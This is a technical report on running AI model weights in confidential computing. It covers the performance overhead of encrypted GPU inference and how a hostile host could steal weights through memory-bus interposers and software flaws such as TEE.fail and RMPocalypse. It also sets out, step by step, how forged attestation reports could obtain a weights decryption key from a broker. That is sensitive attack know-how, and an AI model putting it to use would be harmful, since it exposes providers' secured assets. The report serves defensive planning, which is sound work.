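### Why unpatched software loses a third

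At the end of each step, the CPU copies the new tokens back from the GPU. Serving software normally prepares the next step while this copy runs. In confidential mode, the copy instruction blocks the program until the data has gone through the staging buffer. The CPU can prepare the next step only after that, and the GPU sits idle in the meantime.

Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on Qwen3-8B with unmodified SGLang, another common serving program. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU was idle more often.

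Their test of Nemotron-3-Super-120B supports this explanation. Each step of that model depends on the result of the previous one, so SGLang can't prepare steps in advance in either mode. Confidential mode therefore had no overlap to remove, and the loss was only 1.7 to 2.8%.

The fix is to move the copy to a separate thread, which can wait while the rest of the program keeps running. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, this and NVIDIA's other SGLang patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, the same as on an ordinary machine. Verma and Drean found a similar fix in NVIDIA's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, which lost as little as 1% of its speed in their tests.

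Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, another seller of confidential computing, explain vLLM's slowdown differently. They profiled it on a B300 with 128 concurrent requests, where confidential mode lengthened each step from 21.5 to 30.2 ms. Every step made six small copies of one kind to the GPU, and each copy took 1.39 ms on average instead of 0.03 ms. These six copies account for about 8 of the 8.7 ms added to each step.

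Their own experiments make it doubtful that the copies themselves are so slow. Merging some of the copies or reusing the same memory shortened the step by at most 1 ms. The copies were probably waiting for other transfers most of the time. Turning off vLLM's overlap of steps ("async scheduling") helped much more, raising throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, against 4,522 on an ordinary machine. With overlap off in both modes, confidential mode was only about 1% slower. This fits Asad and Grunseid's account of lost overlap and suggests that the extra time per command matters little once the batch is large.

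Yin and Wang then moved the waiting copy to a separate thread as well. With 512 requests at once, throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on an ordinary machine. By these figures, the change closed about half of the gap and brought vLLM to 92% of normal throughput, although Yin and Wang describe it as recovering up to 92% of the gap.

### Traffic between GPUs

A model spread over several GPUs has a second source of delay. Under tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a model, each GPU computes part of every layer. The GPUs must then add up their partial results, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before the next layer can start. On Blackwell, the NVLink hardware encrypts this traffic.

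Asad and Grunseid put the loss of bandwidth in such collective exchanges at about 10%, but in their own figures the all-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB per second (16%) and another common exchange from 149 to 130 (13%). Plain copies between GPUs lost 11 to 18%. The median delay for very small writes rose about fourfold, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a respondent promised encryption at or near full line speed, which is roughly true of large transfers but not of small ones.

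Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, so encryption probably isn't the main cause of the delay. The researchers suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware adds a fixed delay to each exchange. If so, a provider can reduce the total delay only by making fewer exchanges.

On ordinary servers, the NVSwitch chips can do the additions in an all-reduce, which saves both traffic and GPU time. They can't do this in Blackwell's confidential mode, because they would have to read the data and Blackwell treats them as untrusted. The GPUs must instead send more data to one another and do the additions themselves.

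The slowdown from confidential mode depends heavily on answer length. When the server reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so each all-reduce moves a lot of data and the GPUs have to wait for it. When it writes an answer, it processes one token per request at a time, so the exchanges are small. A long answer therefore spreads the overhead of reading the prompt over more tokens. Asad and Grunseid varied the answer length on MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, using eight GPUs and 1,024-token prompts.

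| Answer length | Overhead |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

The last figure comes from a single run. The repeated tests at the same setting gave about 3%.

A chatbot that writes long explanations would lose little by this measure, while a service that reads documents and returns a one-line classification could lose 14% or more. Long prompts are less of a problem if the answers are also long. With 32,768-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, Asad and Grunseid found no measurable loss.

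Using fewer GPUs for each copy of a model reduces the traffic. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs, compared with about 3% on eight, and four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as eight. Two four-GPU copies would therefore serve almost twice as much as one eight-GPU copy. This is only possible if the model fits on four GPUs, and the trillion-parameter model is too large to fit at one byte per parameter.

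For such a model, the provider can change how it divides the work. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many groups of weights. The provider can distribute the experts over the GPUs and let each GPU handle the attention layers for its own requests, which removes the all-reduce from those layers. Asad and Grunseid tested this on Qwen3.5-397B with 256-token answers. The loss from confidential mode fell from 11.1% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 1.9% at 32,000. For MiniMax-M2.7, whose attention layers were divided between GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5%. The two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so the difference isn't due to the division of work alone.

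### How other tests compare

NVIDIA advertises inference at "up to 98%" of normal speed. Its table for Qwen3.5-397B on an HGX B300 with patched SGLang shows losses between 1.0% and 7.5%. The average loss was 4.9% with 1,024-token prompts and 2.8% with 8,192-token prompts. These results agree well with Asad and Grunseid's figures for patched software, though both tests used patches from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected server without symmetric memory, an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs. A provider that normally uses that option would lose more speed than the table shows.

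The vLLM patches affect speed more than the choice of model does. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, one of the largest open models, on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM. In confidential mode, the server ran at only 52% of its normal speed with a single request, and at 70% with 32 requests and long prompts.

An older GPU with a less specialised setup falls in between. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym published a test of one H100 under TDX on Google's A3 machine. In one part of the test, requests arrived at a fixed rate of ten per second for Mistral-7B and five for Qwen3-30B. In the other, they kept the number of simultaneous requests constant by starting a new one whenever one finished, and averaged three trials for each number.

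At the fixed rate, users waited 21.8% longer for the first token from Mistral and 27.8% longer from Qwen. Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the lower, confidential figure. Dividing by the ordinary machine's throughput, as is usual, gives losses of 15.0% for Mistral and 17.5% for Qwen. Under constant load, the reported gaps of 11.5% to 20.2% correspond to losses of about 10% to 17%.

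Qwen is the larger model, but it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Mistral. The GPU therefore does less arithmetic per token, and the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time, which may explain Qwen's larger loss. Yin and Wang saw the same pattern on a B300, where mixtures of experts lost 25 to 28% and comparable ordinary models lost 13 to 14%. Among ordinary models, larger ones lose less. Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on one H200 and 1% for the 70-billion version.

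Wang and colleagues also show that an average can hide the point where a server becomes overloaded. The confidential machine running Qwen peaked at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while the ordinary machine kept improving up to 40 requests in progress and reached 1.01 per second. With 32 in progress, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential machine and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues advise providers with similar machines to reserve 15 to 25% more capacity and then test with their own traffic.

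For the HGX B300 server in the sample release policy, the best starting estimate of the slowdown is NVIDIA's range of 1 to 7.5%, as long as the provider uses patched software. A provider that serves mostly short answers should plan for about 15%.

Training results differ more. Asad and Grunseid's 10 to 13% figure applies to runs with two-byte numbers, and a run with one-byte numbers took 24% longer. Verma and Drean lost 18 to 21% when they retrained all of a model's weights and 30 to 32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The two teams used different training software, models and GPUs, so their tests don't show which of these caused the difference.

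### Loading a terabyte of weights

A server has to load the whole model every time it starts, and all the weights cross the encrypted PCIe link. If the trillion-parameter model takes 1,000 GB and the provider divides it evenly over eight GPUs, each receives 125 GB. The table shows the loading time at each rate that Asad and Grunseid measured for one GPU's link.

| Rate per GPU | Time to load 125 GB |
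|---|---|
| 51.6 GB per second (mode off) | 2.4 seconds |
| 10 GB per second (mode on) | 12.5 seconds |
| 3.5 GB per second (mode on) | 36 seconds |

These times assume that all eight GPUs load at once without slowing one another down.

Asad and Grunseid don't explain why their two rates differ by a factor of three, but the type of CPU memory may be the reason. Programs often use pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. In confidential mode the GPU can't do this, so pinned memory loses its usual speed advantage. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB per second from pinned memory and 15 from ordinary memory. With the mode off, pinned memory reached 55.7 and ordinary memory 19.2. Asad and Grunseid's test that gave 3.5 GB per second reached 51.6 with the mode off, so it almost certainly used pinned memory.

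Transfer size is another possible reason. In Asad and Grunseid's faster test, the rate rose from 4.9 GB per second for 256 KB blocks to 9.6 GB per second for 64 MB blocks. A program that sends smaller blocks could easily end up near 3.5 GB per second. Neither explanation is certain without the details of the slower test.

A provider can exceed both rates. Asad and Grunseid found that more CPU threads didn't speed up transfers, but they tested only one CUDA context, the environment a program sets up on a GPU. Yin and Wang got about 34 GB per second to one B300 using several processes, each with its own context. At that rate, 125 GB would take under four seconds.

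The loading software can add far more time than the encryption. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, which takes up 63 GB, onto one confidential B300. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, or about 0.2 GB per second. Loading with eight threads took 57 seconds, and a loader that prepared eight contexts in advance took 8.4. Confidential mode was on in all these runs, so the 34-fold slowdown they report is a difference between loaders and doesn't measure the mode's overhead.

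The file also has to be downloaded to the server. Over the 100-gigabit connection from the first section, a terabyte takes 80 seconds, longer than the encrypted transfer to the GPUs even at the slower rate. If loading overlaps with the download, confidential mode may add little to the total time. The added time will also matter little to a provider that restarts its servers only for updates.

Confidential mode slows services more when they constantly switch between models. In a test on one H100, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode when the server had to swap models in and out of GPU memory.

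### Settings that reduce the cost

Yin and Wang's advice, like the other groups', amounts to sending less data across the links and never making the GPU wait for it. Full CUDA graphs and the separate copy thread come first, because the other changes make little difference without them. The table lists those other changes and what each group measured.

| Change | Result in confidential mode | Tested by |
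|---|---|---|
| Turn off vLLM's async scheduling if no patch is available | 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second | Yin and Wang |
| Use four GPUs per copy of the model instead of eight | Overhead about 3% to 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Load from ordinary instead of pinned memory | 4–11 to 15 GB per second | Verma and Drean |
| Move a key-value cache to CPU memory only if requests reuse it | First token after 544 ms instead of 1,615 | Yin and Wang |

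Speculative decoding, a popular way to speed up answers, guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them together. This requires extra communication between CPU and GPU, and in Verma and Drean's tests on one Blackwell GPU it raised confidential mode's overhead from 21–26% to about 70%. It may still be faster than generating one token at a time, so the provider should compare speeds in confidential mode with it on and off.

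In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) also recommends version 3.5.0 or later of OpenSSL, the library that encrypts the transfers, because those versions use newer processor instructions. The gain may be small, since the transfer rate fell by only 3.4% when Yin and Wang switched off a set of such instructions.

### Tuning without the usual instruments

In confidential mode, engineers also lose many of the tools they use to find out why a server is slow. NVIDIA's guide lists the company's profiler, Nsight Systems, as blocked. Asad and Grunseid could start it, but it no longer recorded GPU activity.

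In confidential mode, the GPU's standard timers, called CUDA events, become inaccurate and can even return negative times. This can slow the service, because some serving software times several versions of the same calculation at startup and keeps the fastest. With wrong timings, it may keep a slow one. NVIDIA's patches switch to another clock on the GPU that still works.

The provider can still measure total throughput, the delay for each request and the activity of its own CPU code. For more detail, it can use the unprotected devtools setting, but the key broker won't release the real weights to a GPU in that setting. Random weights of the same size would be adequate for most measurements, although a mixture of experts might distribute its work differently than it would with the real ones. Timings in devtools may also include extra delay, since Asad and Grunseid found that the debug mode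 they used for tracing added delay.

Even a simple speed test can give the wrong result if earlier programs have left the GPU in an abnormal state. For this reason, one of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss when the true loss was 2%. They restarted the machine before every later test.

### What nobody has measured

None of these tests covers a model that runs across several servers, or a service that reads prompts on one server and writes answers on another. A provider whose model needs two servers has no published figure to plan with. The hardware section's estimates for traffic between servers are calculated from the speed of a single link.

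The published measurements also omit the full time from starting a confidential VM to its first answer. Asad and Grunseid left out startup and attestation, and the loading tests start with the key already available. The full startup time determines how many spare servers a provider needs when traffic rises suddenly or a machine fails.

All the 2026 tests described here used Intel TDX. Azure's confidential H100 machine uses AMD SEV-SNP, so its overhead could differ. The test results are mostly averages and medians, but a company that promises its customers a maximum delay also needs to know how long the slowest one per cent of requests take.

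Most of the slowdown figures for Blackwell come from companies that sell the technology or services built on it, and many come from a single run. Yin and Wang had to return their B300 server before they could repeat their best result. A provider can measure the slowdown for its own model in a few days by renting one server and running its real traffic with confidential mode on and off.

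## Attacks by a host with physical access to the machine

A host with physical access to its servers can steal the key that signs their attestation reports, using parts that cost less than $1,000. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, demonstrated this in October 2025 on Intel servers with fully updated firmware. With the stolen key, the host can forge a report that passes the CPU checks, and a key broker that accepts the report will send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine. A software update can't remove the cause, which is how the CPU encrypts its memory.

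### Why repeated ciphertext leaks

A confidential VM's private data leaves the CPU only as ciphertext, but an interposer between a memory module and its socket can record that ciphertext.

Intel and AMD processors compute the ciphertext *C* from the data *P*, a key *K* and the physical address *a* where the data will be stored:

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*)

Because the encryption depends on the address, the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so if the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice under one key, it produces the same ciphertext both times. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, calls this deterministic encryption a major root cause of the recent attacks.

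Suppose a program stores successive yes-or-no answers at one address, and an attacker records the ciphertexts X, Y, X, X. He can't decrypt them, but he knows that the first, third and fourth answers are the same. If he learns from another source that the first answer was yes, he can read all four. By collecting pairs of ciphertexts and known values, he builds a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data.

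A dictionary works only if the data can take few values. AES, the cipher that both manufacturers use, encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and 16 random bytes can take 2¹²⁸ values, too many for a dictionary to cover a random private key. But the key leaks when the CPU calculates with it. Signing software often works through the key a few bits at a time and loads one entry from a small table for each group of bits. With four bits per group, the table has 16 entries, and a dictionary of those 16 shows which entry the software loaded, and therefore four bits of the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

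This method would reveal far less about the weights themselves. At one byte per weight, a 16-byte block holds 16 weights, so even if each weight had only 16 likely values, the block would have 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion. The host would do better to steal a key a few dozen bytes long and use it to get the whole file.

### What TEE.fail obtained

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues attacked the memory bus to work out which addresses a protected program was using (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues cite an equipment price of about $170,000 from that work and call such figures vastly overestimated. They built their own setup from second-hand parts at a price a hobbyist could afford, and were the first to demonstrate a memory-bus attack on server-grade DDR5, the newer of the two memory types in use.

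The attack requires control of the server's operating system as well as the equipment. The host already has that control, but a burglar would have to obtain it separately.

On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies for each CPU. This key normally certifies the attestation key that signs a confidential VM's report. With it, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports with any contents for a VM that did not exist. The CPU had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's verification gives, so a broker that required current firmware would have accepted the report.

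They also showed that Intel could not solve the problem by protecting this key alone. Secret Network, a blockchain, keeps a master key inside Intel enclaves. The researchers extracted a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the master key, without attacking Intel's signing software.

Researchers combined a forged CPU report with a GPU report from another computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running a notebook service and a language-model front end without any protection. They did not break the GPU's confidential mode.

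AMD's newest server processors (Zen 5) have ciphertext hiding, a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential VM's encrypted memory. An interposer gets around it by reading the same ciphertext from the wires. On such a processor, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential VM. The OpenSSL code was "constant-time", a standard precaution against leaks that keeps running time from depending on the key, but this does not hide repeated ciphertext.

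They did not report stealing AMD's attestation key this way. Sakurai names only Intel's technologies as examples of TEEs that hold this key in main memory, and on AMD the security processor signs the reports. AMD's keys can still be vulnerable to other attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret of an older AMD processor using only software.

### BadRAM, WireTap and Battering RAM

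WireTap works like TEE.fail but on the older DDR4 memory. BadRAM and Battering RAM instead use memory aliasing, which makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the CPU does not treat as protected.

BadRAM creates the alias by putting false information in a memory module's configuration chip, so that the module reports the wrong capacity when the server starts (heise online, *BadRAM*). A server administrator can do this in minutes with about $10 of hardware, or in some cases with software only, according to Creative Collaboration's *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* (2024). AMD and Intel responded with firmware that checks for aliases at startup. Battering RAM evades this check because its interposer creates the alias after the server has started (researchers' talk abstract,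 reposted by cysecstream, 2026).

| Attack | Memory | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | The module's configuration chip; sometimes software only | Altered AMD virtual machines that pass attestation | Firmware check at startup |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Recording interposer, under $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation key | None |
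| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Interposer that redirects addresses, under €50 | Reading and writing of memory that Intel SGX protects | Integrity mode on newer Intel CPUs |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Recording interposer, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD confidential VM | None |

The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, its developers' university, and the price of WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. CyberInsider's *BadRAM* describes how that attack affects AMD's attestation.

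For a model provider, TEE.fail is the most important of the four, because the two 2025 attacks on DDR4 concern older servers, while Intel TDX and the latest AMD SEV-SNP run on DDR5 machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms the researchers extended their work to.

### From a stolen key to the weights

No published demonstration extracted a model's weights, but the remaining steps needed to do so can be inferred from the release procedure. The host already has the encrypted weights file, and it knows the approved image's hash because it starts that image itself.

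The host contacts the broker and receives a nonce. It forges a CPU report containing the approved hash, the nonce and its own public key, and signs the report with keys that trace back to the stolen key. It then has genuine GPUs in another server sign the same nonce and adds their reports. The reports pass the broker's checks, so the broker encrypts the weights' key for the host's public key. The host can now decrypt the terabyte of weights on an ordinary computer.

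The host can open and attack a server other than the one that serves the model, as long as the broker accepts that server.

| Machines the broker accepts | Machine the host has to attack |
|---|---|
| Any genuine Intel server with current firmware | Any such server, for example one in the host's laboratory |
| Intel servers on a list that the host signs | The same, because the host can add its laboratory server to the list |
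| Intel servers on the provider's own list | One of the listed servers, even if it is not serving the model at the time |
| AMD servers | The server that receives the key, which can be in a laboratory unless the provider keeps its own list |

The last row differs because the host can't forge a report without AMD's attestation key. It could instead run the provider's unaltered image on an AMD server in its laboratory, let it pass attestation, and then try to recover the weights' key from the server's memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys this way, so the attempt is realistic, although the key for a weights file is used in different calculations.

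A host that steals a machine's Intel key could obtain every weights key that a broker would still release to that machine. These include keys for other providers' encrypted files that the host stores, and keys for models that don't exist yet. Encrypting the weights differently for each server would not help, because every copy contains the same model.

The stolen attestation key can't decrypt recorded past exchanges, because the broker encrypted its replies for a key pair that each confidential VM generated itself. But this protects the weights only if the broker never releases the same decryption key again. A provider normally uses one encrypted weight file for months and releases its key at every start, so the host can use the stolen attestation key to request it again.

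Rezabek explains that an Intel CPU derives its certification key partly from its current patch level, so a firmware update changes the key. If the broker starts to require newer firmware, the stolen key stops working, but the host can repeat the attack on the same server because the update doesn't change the memory encryption. Intel can also revoke the certificate, but only if it learns of the theft, and a host that steals a key for its own use would not report it.

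The broker might detect an extra request, but the host could disguise it as a retry after a failed start, which is common enough in a large data centre. A provider that counts its starts and investigates each failure has some chance of discovering the theft, though only after the host has taken the key.

### The manufacturers' answer

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. It gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. After TEE.fail, Intel also kept its statement that physical attacks are out of scope.

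Intel points to its 2021 publication on SGX in servers, which had already put such attacks outside what its memory encryption was meant to protect against. Against an attacker with physical access, Intel claims only limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay.

A customer could still easily have expected more protection, because Kodalapura, on Intel's own blog, lists protection against "simple" physical attacks such as memory probing among the aims of TDX. An attack using a recorder made from second-hand parts seems simple in that sense.

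The exclusions also leave the CPU's memory as the one part of the system that no manufacturer takes responsibility for protecting from interposers. NVIDIA relies on Intel or AMD to protect it, but both exclude such attacks. The key and the weights pass through this memory on their way to the GPU.

Trusted execution environments block software attacks by the cloud provider but not physical ones, so two nearly opposite claims about them are both right. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their sales pitch as locking out the cloud provider, and *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) also says they can do this. Chuang and colleagues, however, advise that users must make sure they can trust their cloud.

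### Why a guarded data centre is not enough

Defenders of confidential computing usually argue that using an interposer requires physical access to the server, and that cloud companies guard their buildings well. This is a good answer for a hospital worried about burglars breaking into the data center. Building security also helps somewhat against a dishonest technician, who would find it hard to leave measuring equipment attached to a production server without a colleague noticing.

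Physical security at the data centre fails if the company that employs the guards is the adversary. The assumptions behind the published defences mostly reflect this limit. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the trusted organisation's machines. Rezabek treats the data centre as part of the trusted computing base and argues that the cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by using physical access to attack a customer.

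That argument is reasonable for most customers, and no hyperscaler has been publicly accused of such an attack. But Rezabek's comparison depends on what the host would gain, and a frontier model's weights are worth far more to a competitor than most customer data. The argument also doesn't cover a host acting under a secret state order.

### Lists of permitted machines

The list of machine identities in the sample release policy works even against forged reports, because Intel's certificate ties each certification key to the chip it came from. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and several organisations have worked on them since the attacks. For a provider that distrusts its host, the main difference between these lists is who vouches for the machine.

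| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Value against the host |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a cloud company registered with it | None, since it shows only that the report comes from the host's machines |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, the cloud company or a fleet manager | Only if the provider chooses who signs |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Some, because outsiders witness the machine's location |
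| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Only if the provider or its inspector signs |

The clearest change by a manufacturer in 2026 is Intel's platform ownership endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from July, defines it as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Intel does not sign the statement, and the signer need not be the owner, so a model provider could, in principle, endorse the servers it has inspected and accept no other endorsements.

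Intel's tool makes an endorsement valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to withdraw one early, so the draft recommends shorter periods. For a server in a hostile building, a few weeks would be more sensible, with a new inspection before each renewal.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same job for Intel, AMD and Arm processors using ordinary certificates, which the organisation can revoke itself. In his tests, it added about 5 milliseconds to each verification on Intel machines. A list therefore adds little computing time, and the main work is inspecting the servers.

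A host could steal a server's key before the provider adds that server to its list. When a machine enters service, Sakurai suggests clearing any information that could later help someone forge reports, for example with Intel's SGX Factory Reset. The provider's inspector should watch this reset and record the machine's identity afterwards.

Even the provider's own list can't show that someone has opened a listed server.

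### Seals and outside inspection

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) proposes having an outside party certify the hardware's location and using sensors to detect physical access, and names Apple as a company that does this. For a model provider, both the certifier and the sensors would have to be independent of the host.

A seal on the case shows that someone has opened it, but only when an inspector checks it. If inspections are three months apart, a theft could go undiscovered for that long. The provider could then sue or move its next model elsewhere, but the host would already have the current weights. A seal therefore mostly deters a host that cares about being caught.

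A sensor that erases the keys when the case opens would act in time. It would need its own power supply and a direct way to trigger the erasure, because the host controls the server's electricity and its management controller. It would have to detect a hole drilled near the memory modules as well as an open lid. Meeting RAND's requirement that a TEE include protection against physical attack would take something of this kind, which a standard GPU server does not offer.

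Sealing also makes repairs expensive. To replace a failed memory module, a technician has to open the part of the machine where an attacker would install an interposer. The provider could send an inspector to every repair, or have the host take the whole server out of service and remove it from the list. Both options are feasible only for a few dedicated servers.

A provider could further reduce the host's opportunities by keeping the machines in a locked cage and posting its own guard, though it would then be renting little more than floor space and electricity. This would make a secret attack harder to organise, because the host would have to involve people who work near the cage and could no longer give the work to a small team in a laboratory.

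### Encryption that never repeats

The direct remedy is to add a counter *n* that changes with every write:

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *n*, *P*)

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied its encryption so that the same data at the same address produced a new ciphertext each time, which makes a dictionary of ciphertexts useless. It protected up to 512 megabytes, but Intel wanted to support a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues describe deterministic encryption as the trade-off for that increase. According to Sakurai, Intel discontinued the older version partly because of its performance.

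A CPU could detect when an attacker has restored old ciphertext by keeping a counter for each 64-byte cache line, but eight-byte counters would take up an eighth as much space as the data, or 125 GB for a terabyte. The counters need protection too, because an attacker who can restore an old counter together with the old ciphertext would go undetected. Designers usually solve this with a tree of integrity checks whose root stays inside the CPU, but each memory access can then require several more.

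Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption in existing CPUs through microcode, low-level code it can update after sale. As of 2026, Sakurai does not consider waiting for a robust hardware fix realistic. In a technical paper revised in April, Intel (2026) still describes the deterministic method, AES-XTS, as the encryption for data on the memory bus.

The same paper describes an optional integrity mode. For each cache line, the CPU computes a 28-bit code from the ciphertext, the address, some status bits and a secret key, and checks the code when it reads the line back. If an attacker changes or moves the data, the chance of passing the check is about 1 in 268 million. Intel recommends this mode against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The code takes up space that the memory otherwise uses to correct errors, which makes the server somewhat less reliable.

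A provider can ask for the integrity mode, but it won't stop TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic without changing it. Going by Intel's list of its components, the mode's authentication code also doesn't include a counter, so an old memory line should still pass the check if an attacker puts it back at the same address with its old code.

Software can reduce the leak without new hardware, for instance by mixing random values into secret data before writing it to memory. Intel could do this in its signing software to make the attestation key harder to steal. The provider would have to do the same wherever its image handles the weights' key, including in the libraries it uses. Even perfect memory encryption would leave the addresses visible, which Lee and colleagues exploited.

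### Memory inside the GPU package and on the board

The GPU's memory would be an even better target than the CPU's, because it holds the whole model while the model runs. Its exposure depends mainly on where the wires connecting it to the GPU chip run.

| Memory | Location of the wires | Encrypted | What a recording could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory modules | Through a socket on the main board | Yes, deterministically | Keys |
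| H100 and B200 memory | Inside the GPU package | No on the H100, probably not on the B200 | The weights themselves |
| RTX PRO 6000 memory | On the card, between separate chips | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Depends on the encryption method |

Two research papers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, does. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs hold the weights in memory as plaintext, because encryption would slow every access too much. The newer account is more plausible. No cloud offered the B100 in confidential mode when the 2025 paper appeared, so its claim could not have come from a test in the cloud.

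An attacker who recorded unencrypted GPU memory could read it without a dictionary. But to record it, he would have to open the package without resetting the GPU and then tap wires far finer and more numerous than those of a memory socket. Each GPU holds only an eighth of the trillion-parameter model's weights, so he would need eight successful recordings. A state or a large chip company might manage this, but it would probably cost far more than TEE.fail.

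The memory of the RTX PRO 6000 is easier to reach because its chips are soldered onto the card next to the processor. An attacker could attach probes to the card without opening any chip. However, there is no socket for an interposer, and the signals are harder to record because they are several times faster than those of DDR5. Even if NVIDIA's encryption of this traffic is deterministic, it would hide most weights fairly well. A provider should still ask NVIDIA which encryption method the card uses and whether it detects altered data.

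None of the four attacks targeted GPU memory. As long as a broker accepts any up-to-date Intel server, the host has little reason to attack GPU memory, because it can forge a CPU attestation report and get the complete weights file without damaging a GPU.

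## Attacks through software flaws and leaked patterns

A host can also attack a confidential VM with software alone, which lets it work remotely and repeat the attack on thousands of machines without breaking any tamper seals. Most of these attacks exploit a specific flaw that the manufacturer can fix with new firmware or microcode, whereas no update removes the cause of TEE.fail. But the host installs the updates, so the provider needs proof that it has done so.

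### Why a broken confidential VM exposes the weights

The GPU's firewall keeps the host out of GPU memory, but it must give the confidential VM access. The VM also holds the decryption key while it decrypts the weights file, and it has the privileges to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that any compromise of the VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection, even if the GPU is sound.

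A host that breaks into the VM while the model is loading can read the weights' key from memory and decrypt the weights file in its own storage service. If the provider has erased that key by the time the host breaks in, the host can look for the GPU session keys instead and use them to decrypt a recording of the traffic that carried the weights to the GPU. A host that can also change the VM's memory can run its own program there and command the GPU to copy the weights back out. The GPU would accept this command because it is encrypted with the same keys as a legitimate one.

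Researchers have also attacked NVIDIA GPUs directly, for example through their caches. Gu and colleagues point out that these attacks typically assume the attacker has direct access to the victim's GPU. In confidential mode, the host would have to break into the VM to get that access, and once inside, it would have easier ways to obtain the weights.

### Software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP

SEV-SNP keeps security data for every page of memory in the Reverse Map Table (RMP). The processor checks this table to stop the hypervisor from tampering with a confidential VM's pages. In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) showed that a hostile hypervisor can corrupt the table while the processor is setting it up.

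The table is stored in ordinary memory, and once it is complete, its own entries protect it. During setup, AMD's security processor fills in the table while a temporary barrier at the memory controller blocks the main CPU cores. According to *RMPocalypse*, this barrier does not cover the CPU's caches, so the hypervisor can hold a write in a cache until the barrier is gone and then flush it to the finished table.

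The attack needs only one eight-byte write, which corrupts the entry that the protection of all the others depends on. The host can then alter the page that holds a VM's debug setting and attestation hash. It can turn on debugging to read and change the VM's memory. It can also replace the hash so that its own program looks like the provider's approved image, and the broker then sends that program the key to the weights. The attack succeeded every time and affects all three processor generations with SEV-SNP (Zen 3, 4 and 5).

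The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD registered the flaw as CVE-2025-0033. Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry *PT-2025-41795* (2025) lists AMD's EPYC server processors as affected until they receive a BIOS update from the hardware maker. A second flaw in the same setup step became public in February 2026. According to *CVE-2025-29939* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, it could also let a privileged attacker write to the table. A provider therefore has to check for both fixes.

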